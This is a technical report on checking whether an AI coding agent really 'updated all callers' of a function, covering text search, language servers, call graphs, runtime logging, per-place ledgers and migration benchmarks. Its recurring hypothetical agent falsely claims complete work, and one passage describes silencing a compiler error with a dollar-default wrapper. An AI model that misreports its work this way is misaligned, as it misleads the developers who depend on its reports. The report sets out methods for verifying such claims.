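Coccinelle, a tool for C code, combines the search with the edit. Gilles Muller and colleagues built it because each change to an internal Linux library requires matching changes in every driver that depends on it, and making them by hand was slow and introduced errors. The developer writes a "semantic patch", a fragment of code with lines to remove and lines to add, and Coccinelle applies it wherever the code matches. According to Kernel Recipes conference slides, one such patch updated 166 calls in 146 files in 2007, but the tool offers few correctness guarantees and relies on the developer's knowledge of the code. If a driver does the same job in a form the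 patch doesn't describe, Coccinelle leaves that code unchanged and reports no error.

Reference lookup relies on a language server, the program behind an editor's "find references" command. *On Accelerating Grounded Code Development for Research* (2026) describes how the server indexes each symbol's definition and uses, and updates the index as files change. An agent that requests a function's references receives a list of files and positions. Because the server works out which definition each name refers to, it can follow aliases and distinguish functions that share a name.

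The same precision excludes text that isn't code. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes an agent called OpenDev, whose renaming tool uses a language server and leaves strings and comments unchanged. The server also misses a function name in a configuration file, even if the program reads that file and calls the function. But a lookup does return uses that aren't calls, such as imports.

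The index may also cover only part of the program. *Navigation features*, in the documentation for Go's language server, gopls, warns that a reference lookup covers only one build configuration. The results for a symbol defined in `foo_windows.go` never include `bar_linux.go`, even if that file refers to a symbol of the same name. The server's call-hierarchy command omits dynamic calls, whose targets are determined only at run time.

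Some "find references" commands use text search instead of a language server. Sourcegraph's *Search-based code navigation* documents one that searches for the whole word and then filters the results by file type and imports. A checker who compared its results with ripgrep's would be comparing two text searches.

### The 50 calls in the billing program

The agent in the billing example searched for `send_invoice(`. In ripgrep the command is `rg -F 'send_invoice('`, where `-F` makes the program treat the bracket as an ordinary character. It returns 40 calls and the function's definition, which the checker discards. Adding `-u` turns off the ignore rules, so the search includes the generated file and the count rises to 41.

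A lookup on the definition finds 44 calls, assuming the server follows import aliases and its settings exclude the folder with the generated file. It also returns the three dispatch-table entries that store `send_invoice` for later use, but these entries don't show which expressions call it.

| Call sites | Text search, ignored files included | Reference lookup | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 direct | 40 | 40 | 40 |
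| 4 through an alias | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 through a dispatch table | 0 | 0, but 3 table entries | 0 |
| 2 through a name built at run time | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 in the generated file | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total of 50** | **41** | **44** | **45** |

Together, the two lists contain 45 of the 50 calls, a recall of 90%, compared with 80% for the agent's search. Five of those 45 calls still have two arguments, so the agent's claim that it "updated all callers" is false. Finding the five calls missing from both lists takes either a call graph, which maps the functions that call each other, or a recording of the program as it runs.

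### What a language server adds for an agent

Few people have measured how the choice of search tool affects agents. In *Does a Language Server Save Tokens for Coding Agents?*, Xu (2026) asked Claude models to list every call site of a given function. In the main test, Claude Opus 4.8 made three attempts with each set of tools at each of five functions from `requests`, a Python library for fetching web pages. Xu scored the agent's lists against the references found by pyright, a language server for Python.

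| Tools available to the agent | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Text search only | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Reference lookup only | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| Both, with a free choice | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Both, with an instruction to try lookup first | 0.77 | 0.67 |

Reference lookup removed false matches, which were comments, strings and unrelated symbols with the same name, but it did not help the agent find more of the real occurrences. The perfect precision is less impressive than it looks, because pyright produced both the agent's results and the answer key.

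Xu blames the missing third on agents that stop before they have listed everything, but the answer key may be the cause. With text search alone, Claude Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 all had the same average score for precision and recall combined (an F1 of 0.706). If thoroughness were the limit, Haiku should have done worse, since in a separate test it needed about 13 times as much text as Opus to find the right file. A language server's references include imports and other uses that aren't calls. If Xu kept those in the key, an agent that correctly listed only the calls would lose recall. The result is therefore decent evidence that neither tool had better recall in this test, but poor evidence that agents typically miss a third of the callers.

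How much reference lookup improves precision depends on how distinctive the function's name is. In `hono`, a TypeScript web framework with functions called `html` and `stream`, lists from text search had a precision of 0.51. For one function, `parseAccept`, it was 0.07. In `remeda`, a TypeScript library with more distinctive names, text search had a precision of 1.00, and lookup did not improve it. Text search works well for a name like `send_invoice`, but a search for `send` would return many false matches along with the real calls.

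Xu then tested whether the tools helped agents change code by having them rename six helper functions in `requests`, each used in two to six files. An attempt failed if the library no longer loaded or if a text search still found the old name. With text search, the agents succeeded every time. With a lookup that returned only file names and line numbers, they succeeded in 67% of attempts and missed an occurrence in the rest. Adding the surrounding lines of code to each result raised the success rate to 83%. The paper's abstract says that location-only lookup failed three-quarters of the renames, but the results table contradicts this.

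When `default_hooks` was renamed, both versions of lookup missed a comment that mentioned the function, though Pyright had returned all six real references. The program would have run correctly with the old name in the comment, so the miss counts as a failure only because a rename is supposed to change the text everywhere. For the claim "updated all callers", the comment doesn't matter but calls through an alias do, which favours lookup.

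Xu calls the results preliminary. They come from a single author, three small repositories and one family of models, with five or six tasks in most tests and two or three attempts at each. The models had probably seen these libraries in training. Because the answer key comes from the language server pyright, a tool loses no points for missing a call that pyright also missed, so the study can't show how many run-time names the agents missed. The paper was also still being revised, and its limitations section lists the editing tests as not run, although the results section reports them.

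Giving an agent a lookup tool doesn't ensure that the tool helps. In Xu's listing test, models that could choose either method used lookup for about half of their searches, but Opus scored the same as with text search alone. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?*, gave an agent an optional call-graph tool for 20 programming tasks, but it mostly used grep. They therefore listed each function's callers in a comment beside it, where a text search would return them. This made agents 2.2 percentage points better at finding the functions they needed to change and increased their input by about 10%. The comments omit any callers that the analysis missed.

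### Lists that are cut short

Even a well-chosen search can miss matches. By default, ripgrep skips hidden files, binary files and files excluded by ignore rules, including rules in parent folders and the user's global settings. It also does not follow symbolic links, which are pointers to files stored elsewhere. A search restricted to shell scripts with `--type sh` omits a script whose filename has no extension. A personal configuration file can add options to every command, so the same command may return different results on two machines unless the user adds `--no-config`. ripgrep's guide recommends repeating the `-u` option as a quick test for hidden results. A single `-u` includes ignored files, `-uu` adds hidden ones and `-uuu` adds binary ones.

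Agents also limit search results, because long results fill the model's context. Bui explains that OpenDev caps a search at 50 matches and 30,000 characters. The 40 direct calls in the billing program would fit, but a search of a program with 60 would miss ten, and a broader search that also returned comments and imports might miss some calls too.

How often tool output is truncated depends on the agent's design. Kumar and Pandey (2026), in *TurnCost*, examined 56,164 tool outputs from 600 programming runs by open-weight models and found a truncation notice in 518. These were under 1% of outputs but occurred in 367 of the 600 runs. When the notice included advice, such as narrowing the query, agents narrowed the query in their next step 76.9% of the time. They did so 44.0% of the time after a notice without advice, though there were only 50 such cases. The records don't show whether the agents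 recovered the missing text, and the count excludes truncation without a notice.

*Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) reports that one deployed agent's software, which limited tool results to 6,000 characters, cut 3,827 of 11,189 results (34%). The software kept the beginning of each result and discarded the rest, so a field's position decided whether the model received it. In a set of 742 calls, one field of the cut results reached the model 4.7% of the time and another 99.3%. A search tool that lists matches in a fixed order and cuts them the same way would hide the same folders on every search.

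A limit on search results can cause mistakes even when the agent has been told about it. WorkBench is a set of simulated office tasks, such as scheduling meetings and updating customer records, in which many of the search tools return at most five results, as their descriptions state. *WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026) describes a search that returned five calendar events, which the model treated as the complete set instead of searching again with narrower terms. Even the strongest models still occasionally make this mistake, although the best one completes 97.7% of the tasks. The limit had also made questions about who had the fewest tasks impossible to answer correctly, so Styles and Miller raised that tool's limit to 200. A checker should suspect that results are missing whenever the number returned exactly equals the limit, such as five events or 50 matches.

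These errors often start in the tool. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) examined 15 scientific tools that agents can use and recorded 134 problems in 91 test cases. The most common problem was incomplete results, which occurred 28 times. The agent misinterpreted what it received in only five instances. The cases were chosen to illustrate the failures, so these counts don't give failure rates.

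Reference lookup can also miss occurrences if its index hasn't loaded. When Xu requested the references to a function from a freshly started pyright, it returned only the definition. Waiting 40 seconds changed nothing, because pyright loads files as an editor opens them. After Xu's program opened every source file, the same request returned 14 references. This took about 15 seconds for 19 files and would take longer in a large project. A TypeScript server also returned a single result for a function used in 108 files until it finished indexing about ten seconds later. Nothing in such a result shows that the list is incomplete, so an agent could conclude that nobody calls the function.

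Results also depend on the language server. For one function in `requests`, pylsp returned 5 of 15 references, while pyright returned 14. Xu had planned to use pylsp for the answer key but dropped it for this reason.

### Making two lists separately

A checker can guard against most of these failures with a few extra steps:

1. Search the text for the bare name with the filters off, and get the number of matches before the matches themselves. In the billing program, `rg -uuu --no-config -F -c 'send_invoice'` prints a count for each file, which is usually short enough to escape the output limits.
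2. Look up the references from the definition. Before trusting the list, make sure that it includes a caller already known to exist in another file.
3. Record each query exactly, with its options, the folder, the commit, the tool's version, any result limit and the number of results. Another person can then repeat the search and notice what it left out.
4. Have someone who hasn't seen the first list make the second, working from the developer's request.
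5. Merge the lists and explain every entry that appears on only one of them.
6. After the edit, search for the old form of the code.

The person who makes the second list should not see the first, because a list reflects its maker's assumptions about names, folders and what counts as a caller. Someone asked to confirm 40 direct calls will probably check those 40 and not look for others. An agent can make the second list if it starts with an empty conversation, as OpenDev's subagents do. However, the lead agent writes the subagents' instructions, and it can pass on its own mistake by including its search pattern. The second agent should also have to use a different method, since agents that can choose tend to use text search. None of these studies compared separate lists with a single one, so the size of the benefit is unknown, but Xu's free-choice result suggests that giving one agent both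 tools is not a substitute for making separate lists.

Entries that appear on only one list can lead to other places to check. In the billing program, 40 calls appear on both lists, one only in the text search and four only in the lookup. The call found only by text search leads to a build script that may write other files, and the four found only by lookup lead to an alias that other modules may also import. The overlap can also be used to estimate how many calls both lists missed, but only if the two methods tend to miss different places. That estimate isn't justified here, because both methods miss calls made through the table and calls that use names built at run time.

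Searching for the old form works best when the pattern matches only old code. After a rename, the old name is enough, and Xu used it to score the agents. After the change to `send_invoice`, a text search for the name returns both edited and unedited calls, so someone has to count the arguments in each. The Semgrep pattern `billing.send_invoice($CUSTOMER, $AMOUNT)` avoids this by matching only calls with exactly two arguments. The checker should first run it on the commit before the edit, where it should match the 40 direct calls and the four alias calls. If it matches nothing there, the pattern is faulty, and an empty result after the edit would not show that the calls were updated.

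On the agent's finished work, the same pattern should still match the four alias calls, plus the one in the generated file if the scan includes that folder. These matches refute the agent's claim without anyone having to read the 40 edited calls. Once someone fixes those five, the search will find nothing, even though the calls through the table and the run-time names still lack a currency. The search also can't detect the three calls with hard-coded dollars, because they have the right number of arguments.

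## Finding every caller by static analysis and by running the program

Text search and reference lookup together found 45 of the 50 calls to `send_invoice`, missing three made through dispatch tables and two made through names built at run time. To find these five, a checker has to trace how the function gets to each call. Static analysis does this from the source code, without running the program. A recorded run shows the calls made during that run.

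### How a tool builds a call graph

A call graph has a node for each function and an edge from one function to another if the first may call the second. The callers of `send_invoice` are the functions with an edge leading to it. A tool usually builds the graph starting from the program's entry points, the functions where execution can begin. It works out which functions each call expression there could run, adds an edge for each, and repeats this for each newly reached function until it finds no more.

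A tool can easily work out which function `send_invoice(customer, total)` calls. This is harder when the program stores functions in variables or tables, because the tool then has to track where each function is copied. *Automatic Root Cause Quantification for Missing Edges in JavaScript Call Graphs* (Chakraborty, Olivares and colleagues, 2022) describes a second graph that does this. Its nodes are functions, storage locations and call expressions, and an edge means that the program may copy a function from one node to the other. If a path leads from a function to a call expression, the tool adds that call to the call graph.

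In their example, an object holds two functions named `MyName` and `MyPhone`. The program calls the first with `obj.MyName()` and the second with `obj["My" + "Phone"]()`. The tool misses the second call because it doesn't work out that the joined text spells `MyPhone`. `getattr(billing, "send_" + kind)` in the billing program is harder to resolve, because the value of `kind` may not be anywhere in the source.

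Method calls are harder to trace because a subclass can override a method, replacing its parent's version. A call to `notifier.send()` may therefore run different code depending on what `notifier` holds. Three standard algorithms estimate which versions a call could run. Class-hierarchy analysis includes the version in any class that fits the variable's type. Rapid type analysis narrows this to classes from which the program creates objects. Control-flow analysis also tracks which objects could reach the variable, which in principle gives the shortest list.

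Static analysis can miss a call whose target depends on a string. A Java program can load a class by name, which is a form of reflection, the ability of a program to inspect or use its own parts through their names. *Agentic Root Cause Reasoning and Localization of Unsoundness in Static Call Graph Analysis* (Rafieian, Hicks and Wei, 2026) gives a short program that puts the string "Target" in a variable, loads the class of that name and calls its `hello` method. The analysis framework OPAL misses the call to `hello` because its code handles only a string written directly in the loading expression.

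Other calls have no call expression. A Python class can define a property, so that reading `invoice.total` runs a function even though the line looks like ordinary data access. A `with` block, which Python programs use to open and close resources, runs one method on entry and another on exit. Frameworks also call a program's functions. When an Android app calls `execute()` to start a background task, Android runs the app's `doInBackground` method, which nothing in the app's own code calls.

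### Why practical tools leave calls out

A call graph is sound if it contains every call that any run could make. A tool can try to make its graph sound by adding an edge wherever it cannot rule one out. For the `getattr` call, that means an edge to every function in the billing module, or only to those whose names begin with `send_` if the tool can interpret the joined text. Doing this throughout a large program makes the list of callers too long to check.

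*Total Recall?* (Helm, Keidel and colleagues, 2024) measured this trade-off on Batik, a Java image-processing program, by running it on a large collection of inputs, recording the calls and comparing them with call graphs from several frameworks. OPAL's class-hierarchy analysis found 93.1% of the recorded calls, but the recording confirmed only 0.9% of its 5.0 million edges. OPAL's control-flow analysis found only 58.2% of the calls, but the recording confirmed 21.6% of its roughly 129,000 edges. The true share of correct edges is higher in both cases, since the runs didn't make every possible call.

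Most static analysis tools treat most of a language soundly but knowingly leave out a few features that are impractical to handle, a practice Livshits and colleagues (2015) named "soundiness". Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski (2026) report in *When Static Reachability Says No* that Livshits and colleagues argued that practical whole-program analyses are unsound by design, and that researchers should compare the results with observed behaviour and report the effects of the omissions. These omissions are a particular problem for a claim that every caller was found, because a tool usually prints no warning when it skips a call.

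### How many calls the tools find

*On the Recall of Static Call Graph Construction in Practice* (Sui, Dietrich and colleagues, 2020) compares the results of static analysis on 31 Java programs with what ran when the programs were tested. The median recall was 0.884, which is a common reference point for Java. The best support for dynamic language features raised the median to 0.935 but made the analysis much slower. The main causes of misses were objects that native code (compiled code outside Java) creates or accesses, and calls that Java's runtime system makes by itself.

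That figure is now mostly of historical interest. As Helm and colleagues point out, it measures the share of methods that the analysis reached, and a method counts as reached if the tool knows of any one of its callers. A developer who needs every caller needs the share of calls found instead, which can be much lower. On Batik, the framework Doop reached 65.4% of the recorded methods but found only 30.0% of the recorded calls. Helm and colleagues also object to recording calls from tests. A test can start from a function where the real program never starts, so the recording may include calls that the static analysis had no reason to cover.

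Newer results differ so much between tools that no single figure for Java is useful. *Tai-e* (2022) reports that the framework of the same name found 91.3% of call edges on average, against 68.4% for Doop, though the framework's own developers made the comparison. A single expression can also make a large difference. In Xerces, a Java library for reading XML files, the test program selects a class by name through a system setting. None of the control-flow analyses that Helm and colleagues tried could determine which class it selects, and all of them produced an empty call graph for the library's core package.

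Android results are worse. In *Call Graph Soundness in Android Static Analysis*, Samhi, Just and colleagues (2024) ran 13 tools on 1,000 apps and found that on average the tools missed 61% of the methods that ran. The tools with more precise call graphs tended to miss more.

PyCG is the usual reference for Python. Its developers reported recall of about 70% on five programs whose call graphs they had drawn by hand. PyCG had passed 92% of small tests of individual language features, so such tests predict little about performance on real programs. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2023) later reported that their tool, JARVIS, which covers more of the language, had recall at least 20% higher than PyCG's. But Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski note that JARVIS misses calls to functions stored in lists, tuples and dictionaries. It would therefore probably miss calls made through the billing program's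 dispatch tables.

*DyPyBench* (Bouzenia, Krishan and Pradel, 2024) compared PyCG's call graphs with recorded runs of 39 Python projects and found that the graphs contained only 49% of the recorded call edges. Much of the gap is irrelevant to finding the callers of `send_invoice`. Of the called functions that PyCG missed, 59% were methods of Python's built-in types, such as the one that trims spaces from text, and about 12% were functions that the two tools named differently. Leaving out the missed built-in methods and counting the naming mismatches as found raises the share of called functions in PyCG's graphs from 48.5% to nearly 80%. This estimate is rough and generous, and it counts functions, not calls.

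| Source | Programs | Functions found | Call edges found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sui and colleagues | 31 Java programs | 88.4% (median) | Not measured |
| *Tai-e*, four tools | Java programs | 78.1% to 95.9% | 68.4% to 91.3% |
| Helm and colleagues, seven analyses | Batik | 62.3% to 97.6% | 30.0% to 93.1% |
| Samhi and colleagues, 13 tools | 1,000 Android apps | 39% (average) | Not comparable |
| PyCG's developers | Five Python programs, against graphs drawn by hand | Not comparable | About 70% |
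| Bouzenia and colleagues, PyCG | 39 Python projects | 48.5% | 49% |

### Two programs where "unreachable" was usually wrong

Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski tested how missing call graph edges affect claims that code is unreachable. Developers often rely on such claims to discard security scanners' warnings. A single run that enters a function the graph marks as unreachable shows that the graph was wrong.

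They used Joern, an open-source analysis tool, to build call graphs for two Python command-line programs. Asciinema records and replays terminal sessions, and Sublist3r looks for a website's subdomains. They then ran both programs and recorded which functions executed.

Joern's graph for asciinema reached 11 of 134 functions and left the other 123 marked unreachable, but 113 of those ran when the program was executed. In Sublist3r, 19 of the 24 functions marked unreachable ran. Some of the asciinema runs came from scenarios that the researchers wrote after seeing which functions were marked unreachable, but the project's own test script alone executed 86 of the 123. These counts of wrongly marked functions are lower bounds, since a function that didn't run may still be reachable.

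The researchers began with the five projects for which PyCG's developers had drawn graphs by hand, and studied the two in which those graphs disagreed with Joern's. In a third project the graphs agreed on all 23 unreachable functions, but the researchers didn't run it because it needs trained models and data. The other two didn't suit the method. This selection favours programs for which at least one graph is wrong, so these results are not estimates for Python programs in general.

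The cause of these errors generalizes better than their rate. asciinema's main function registers a class for each subcommand, such as recording or playback, and later runs the class for the user's chosen subcommand with `args.cmd(...)`. Joern didn't connect that expression to the classes. Adding three edges restored the link and made 27 of the executed functions reachable. A fourth edge, for a function passed as a parameter's default value, added another 23, so four missing edges accounted for 50 of the 113 wrong verdicts. Reaching all 113 functions took 50 edges in total, most of which added a single function.

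A call graph can therefore have good recall and still be wrong about most of the program if one of the few missing edges is near an entry point. A list of callers can be incomplete for the same reason. If an analysis never reaches the year-end billing code, it may not look for calls to `send_invoice` there.

Two call graphs can agree and both be wrong. Joern's graph and the hand-drawn one marked the same 66 asciinema functions as unreachable, but 57 of them ran. The hand-drawn graphs also lack calls that the researchers observed. The one for Sublist3r is missing 21 of 87 direct calls, all of them ordinary method calls that reach an overriding version. PyCG's 70% is therefore less reliable too, because it was measured against these incomplete graphs.

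### Making the build list the callers

A compiler can do better than a call-graph tool if the language lets it check every use of a function. Rafieian and colleagues remark that a sound type system restricts programs to a subset that tools can analyse soundly. A developer can take advantage of this by deliberately breaking the function and reading the errors:

1. Start from a build with no errors that includes the tests, the generated files and every platform the project supports.
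2. Rename `send_invoice` and leave nothing under the old name. Each error about an unknown name marks a place that uses the function, either to call it or to store it.
3. Restore the name and make `currency` a required argument with no default value. The errors now mark the uses that still have the old form.
4. Fix those uses and build again until no errors remain. One build may not show them all, since Java's compiler prints at most 100 errors unless told otherwise.

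The second step lists all the callers, and the third lists those that still need updating. If the agent claims to have updated every caller, the checker only needs to run the third step on the finished code and see whether the build succeeds.

In Rust or Java, the compiler can also catch calls through a dispatch table. Suppose the billing program were in Rust, with a table declared to hold functions that take a customer and an amount. Once `send_invoice` needs a third argument for the currency, the compiler rejects its entry in the table. If the developer changes the table's type to match, the compiler rejects every call through the table that still passes two arguments. But a developer or agent can also silence the first error with a wrapper function that always supplies dollars. The build then succeeds, and calls through the table use dollars even for customers who should be billed in another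 currency.

| Kind of call | Rust or Java compiler | Python type checker |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, or through an alias | Error | Error, if it checks the code containing the call |
| Through a dispatch table | Error at the table entry, then at each call | Depends on the table's declared or inferred type |
| Through a name built at run time | No error in Java; ordinary Rust has no equivalent | No error |
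| In a generated file | Error, if the build includes the file | Error, if the checker's settings include the file |

Even in strongly typed languages, the compiler can miss callers. Java's compiler can't check a method name that the program passes as text. If a second version of the method accepts two arguments, old two-argument calls still compile, but they use that version. Rust's compiler skips code meant for another platform. A separate program that uses the function produces no errors until somebody compiles it against the new version.

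In Python, the developer needs a separate type checker, such as mypy or pyright. By default, mypy doesn't check the bodies of functions that have no type annotations, which may be most of the functions in an older program. Python's `getattr` with a computed name returns a value of type `Any`, so the checker accepts any use of it. A clean result from a type checker is therefore no evidence about the two calls through run-time names in the billing program, and it may be little evidence about the three through the tables.

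### Following the tables, then logging the rest

A checker can find the three table calls by hand, starting from the table entries that the reference lookup returned. For each table that contains one of these entries, the checker finds the expressions that take a function out of the table and keeps those whose key can select `send_invoice`. A call-graph tool traces values in the same way. The key in `ACTIONS["invoice"]` is written out, so the target is certain. Adding the three calls brings the list from 45 to 48.

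If `kind` comes from a database, it takes a run to settle the two calls through run-time names. The simplest recording puts the log in the function itself, so that it captures each use of the old form however the caller found the function. The developer temporarily gives `currency` a default value again:

```python
def send_invoice(customer, amount, currency=None):
    if currency is None:
        log.warning("send_invoice called without a currency", stack_info=True)
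        currency = "USD"
    ...
```

The `stack_info` option adds the chain of calls to each log entry, including the caller's file and line. Old callers continue to send invoices in dollars, so a missed one no longer crashes. The log can also reveal callers that no search of the repository could find, such as a script on somebody else's machine that imports the billing code.

Each log entry proves that a caller exists, but an empty log proves only that no old-style call happened during the recording. Suppose one of the two run-time names is used in monthly billing and the other only in year-end corrections. One month of logging raises the list from 48 calls to 49. The fiftieth appears only when the year-end job runs, and nothing in the first month's log shows that it is missing.

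How much code a run reaches depends on its inputs. The test suites in Bouzenia and colleagues' collection executed 82% of the lines of code, which is high. Yet on the 39 projects, the test runs recorded only 6,306 distinct call edges, while PyCG's static graphs had 60,565. Some of the static edges can't occur in practice, but the researchers attribute the many callers missing from the recordings to code that the tests didn't run. Samhi and colleagues sent random taps and other inputs to each Android app for five minutes and reached 8% of its methods on average.

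Better inputs make more of the code run. Helm and colleagues started with public test files for a database program, which ran 45% of its branches (the alternative paths at each decision). Adding their own files to reach parts that had not run raised this to 51%, and using a fuzzer, a program that generates new inputs by altering existing ones, raised it to 58%. For the billing program, the checker could query the database for the values `kind` takes and run the code once with each. This would find both remaining calls without waiting for the year to end, provided the database already contains every value that matters.

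Recording every call in a program is slow. Bouzenia and colleagues' recordings took 215 minutes per project on average, while the same tests took 71 seconds without recording. Logging one function adds almost no overhead, so a team can leave it on in the live system.

Recording a run can also help a static analysis predict calls in other runs. *Heaps Don't Lie* (2019) describes a tool that takes snapshots of a Java program's memory during a run and gives them to the analysis. After a run on a small input, the analysis found almost all the calls that the program made on a larger input. A narrower recording technique missed more than 20% of them.

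### A third verdict

Before anyone runs the code, the checker has 48 certain calls and two `getattr` expressions that might be calls. The accurate label for those two is "unknown". Leaving them out would make an incomplete list look complete. Counting them as callers would be a guess, and would also bring in `getattr` expressions elsewhere that have nothing to do with invoices. One certain caller still in the old form refutes the claim "updated all callers". If every certain caller is correct but an unknown remains, the claim is undecided, and the checker can name the unresolved expressions.

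The practical objection to this is that large Python programs are full of calls that no tool can resolve, and a developer can't act on a verdict of "unknown" for half the program. Whether a third verdict is useful therefore depends on the rule for assigning it.

Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski tested one such rule. It changed "unreachable" to "unknown" if the function or its file showed signs of an incomplete graph. The signs included a name that marks the function as private or as one that Python calls implicitly, no known connections to any other function, and very few connections in the surrounding file. The rule corrected 62 of the 113 wrong verdicts in asciinema and 15 of the 19 in Sublist3r. Most of these corrections depended on the function's name. Without that sign, the rule corrected 14 in asciinema and none in Sublist3r.

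The rule also failed in the cases that mattered most. Five security warnings in asciinema had an "unreachable" verdict although the functions they concerned ran, and the rule changed none of the five. Those functions have ordinary names and many known connections. The missing edge is several calls above them, at the command dispatch, and the rule inspects only the function and its file. The researchers also couldn't tell whether the rule leaves correct verdicts unchanged, because only 10 and 5 verdicts went uncontradicted. When they analysed programs as libraries, with every public function and the constructors of public classes as entry points, the rule changed every "unreachable" verdict to "unknown", including all 5,322 in one collection.

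These results are evidence against that rule more than against the verdict. A better rule would mark the place where the analysis could not resolve a call, such as `args.cmd(...)` in asciinema, and treat whatever that expression might call as unknown. Rafieian and colleagues built something close to this for Java, called CGRizz. It finds calls that happen at run time but are missing from a static graph. An AI agent then traces each missing call to the code in the analysis tool that caused the miss and inserts a warning there. When the modified tool finds the same pattern in another program, it prints the warning without the user having to run that program.

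They tested the warnings on programs that had not been used to produce them. By their estimate, the warnings covered 74% of the missed calls for the framework WALA, 82% for Soot and 92% for OPAL, although WALA's result varied greatly with the choice of programs. On eight further programs they ran the modified tools directly, and the warnings covered between 75% and 83% of the causes. Between a tenth and a quarter of the misses would still produce no warning, so a list without warnings may be incomplete. The researchers did not measure how many warnings are false alarms, because a call that nobody has observed may still be possible, so the practical objection remains unanswered. This report has no comparable test for Python.

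A developer can also reduce the unknowns by rewriting the code that causes them. Rafieian and colleagues gave a coding agent their reports on 47 missed calls and asked it to remove the cause without changing the program's behavior. It succeeded in 30 cases. They judged success by running newly generated tests and checking whether the call was still missing from the graph. In the billing program, an agent could replace `getattr(billing, "send_" + kind)` with a table that maps each permitted kind to its function. A reference lookup would then find the entry for `send_invoice`, and the two expressions would no longer depend on a name that exists only at run time.

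## Checking that every place found was changed correctly

Suppose a checker has found all 50 calls to `send_invoice`, 40 of which the agent edited. That doesn't settle whether the agent "updated all callers" correctly, because three of the edited calls pass `"USD"` for customers who pay in euros. Counting arguments doesn't reveal these errors, and a type checker accepts them because every currency code is a string.

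A search for calls whose third argument is a quoted currency code would find these three. But it would also return a correct call in a module that serves only American customers, and it would miss a call that passes the company's default currency through a variable. The code alone doesn't show which currency is right, so the checker has to compare each call with the customers' accounts.

*Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (Ziftci, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the same kind of fault in a toy shop's program whose ID numbers have to grow from 32 to 64 bits. One line reads the first bit of a toy's ID by shifting the ID 31 places. The shift should now be 63 places, but the line still compiles with 31 because the function it calls already accepts 64-bit numbers. A developer can therefore find this line, see that it compiles and leave the wrong shift in place.

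### One row for each place

A checker can keep a ledger with one row per place. Each row names the place, the change that the request calls for there, the evidence that the change is right, and a status: changed, deliberately left or unresolved. After the agent's report on the billing program, some of the rows might look like this:

| Place | Expected change | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
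| `orders.py`, direct call | Pass the customer's currency | A test with a euro customer produced an invoice in euros | Changed |
| `renewals.py`, direct call | Pass the customer's currency | The call passes `"USD"`, but a database query shows that these customers pay in euros | Unresolved: wrong edit |
| `refunds.py`, call through `bill` | Pass the customer's currency | The call still has two arguments | Unresolved: missed place |
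| Generated file | Change the build script and regenerate the file | The build script is the same as before | Unresolved: missed place |
| Example in the manual | None | The developer excluded documentation | Deliberately left |

Before reading the edit, the checker should use the request to work out the expected change and write it down, since someone who reads the edit first may take `"USD"` for the intended value. The evidence should be a check that another person can repeat, such as a test or a query. The agent's statement that it updated the call doesn't count.

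Every row starts as unresolved, so a place that nobody looked at can't pass as finished. A row becomes "changed" only when the place meets the condition, so an edited call with the wrong currency stays unresolved. A row becomes "deliberately left" only when the developer has accepted a reason for leaving the place alone. For the invented agent, 37 of the 50 calls are marked changed and 13 stay unresolved. Ten of the 13 are missed places, which the agent should have changed but didn't. The other three are wrong edits, which the agent made but which fail the condition.

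Stating the expected change can also help the agent that does the work. *RefactorPlatform* (Ben Amor, Mali and colleagues, 2026) tested a small model on 100 tasks that each required changes in 2 to 31 files. The model completed 73% of them when the instructions covered what to change, where and how, 64% when they left out how, and 48% when they described only the type of change. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences mean little, but the difference between 73% and 48% is large.

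For Google's ID migration, Ziftci and colleagues built something close to a ledger. The system starts from an ID field, follows references to it up to five steps away, and sorts each place it finds into one of four categories. "Not-migrated" places certainly need the change, "irrelevant" ones certainly don't, "relevant" ones use the ID and need a closer look, and developers investigate "left-over" ones by hand. The system runs every night until no place is outstanding. Over twelve months, three developers used it for 39 migrations with 93,574 edits, 69% of which a language model wrote. They estimated that it halved the time the work took.

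A reader checking a claim can't use these categories to tell finished work from work that was never necessary, because a test that already uses a large ID and a line that never needed changing both count as irrelevant. The system can also miss places because it is limited to five steps, as Ziftci and colleagues acknowledge. They rely on tests and, in some cases, a slow release to catch the resulting problems.

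A ledger also has to allow new rows during the work. In *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* (2026), a case study of one large change to a 717,000-line program, the plan listed 160 files, but the finished change touched 189. A ledger fixed when the plan was written would have had no row for at least 29 of them. The audits stopped after the sixteenth and seventeenth rounds both found nothing, before anyone had run the program. It is sensible to stop auditing after two empty rounds, but they show only that this kind of audit was no longer finding anything.

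### Why passing tests don't show that the work happened

A test is evidence that a row was changed correctly only if the old code fails it. The billing program used to send every invoice in dollars, so a test with a dollar customer would have passed before the agent changed anything. A test with a euro customer fails on the old program and passes on a correct new one.

For some changes, no such test of behaviour exists. A migration replaces the technology that a program is built on, such as its programming language, and should leave the program's behaviour as it was. Let O(R) be everything that a user or another program can observe about the program in repository R. A correct migration from R_old to R_new has

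O(R_new) = O(R_old)

A test suite compares some of the observable behavior of the repository the agent returns with that of the original. If the agent changed nothing, the repository passes every test. Adding more tests doesn't help, because the original passes those too.

Hong, Chi and colleagues, in *SWE Refactor Bench* (August 2026), call this problem "blindness" and designed their benchmark around it. The benchmark has 20 migrations of real open-source projects. Seven replace the programming language, seven the framework (the library that an application is organised around), three the platform the program runs on, and three the tools that build it. One task moves the database SQLite to WebAssembly, a format for running programs in browsers and other restricted settings. Another replaces the build tool Maven with Gradle in a Java library. Agents had between 6 and 30 hours per task and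 no network access beyond the connection to their model. The tests covered eight models in 26 combinations of model and reasoning effort. Each combination attempted every task once, for a total of 520 runs.

Each submission had to pass three stages:

| Stage | How it works | Runs that stopped there |
|---|---|---|
| Migration audit | A model reads the old and new code and answers 5 to 10 questions per task about whether the new technology has replaced the old | 180 |
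| Behaviour checks | A program compares the submission with outputs recorded from the original, 130,118 across the 20 tasks, and a single difference fails it | 252 |
| Verifying agents | Six agents have an hour each to write a test that the original passes and the submission fails | 60 |
| Passed all three | | 28 |

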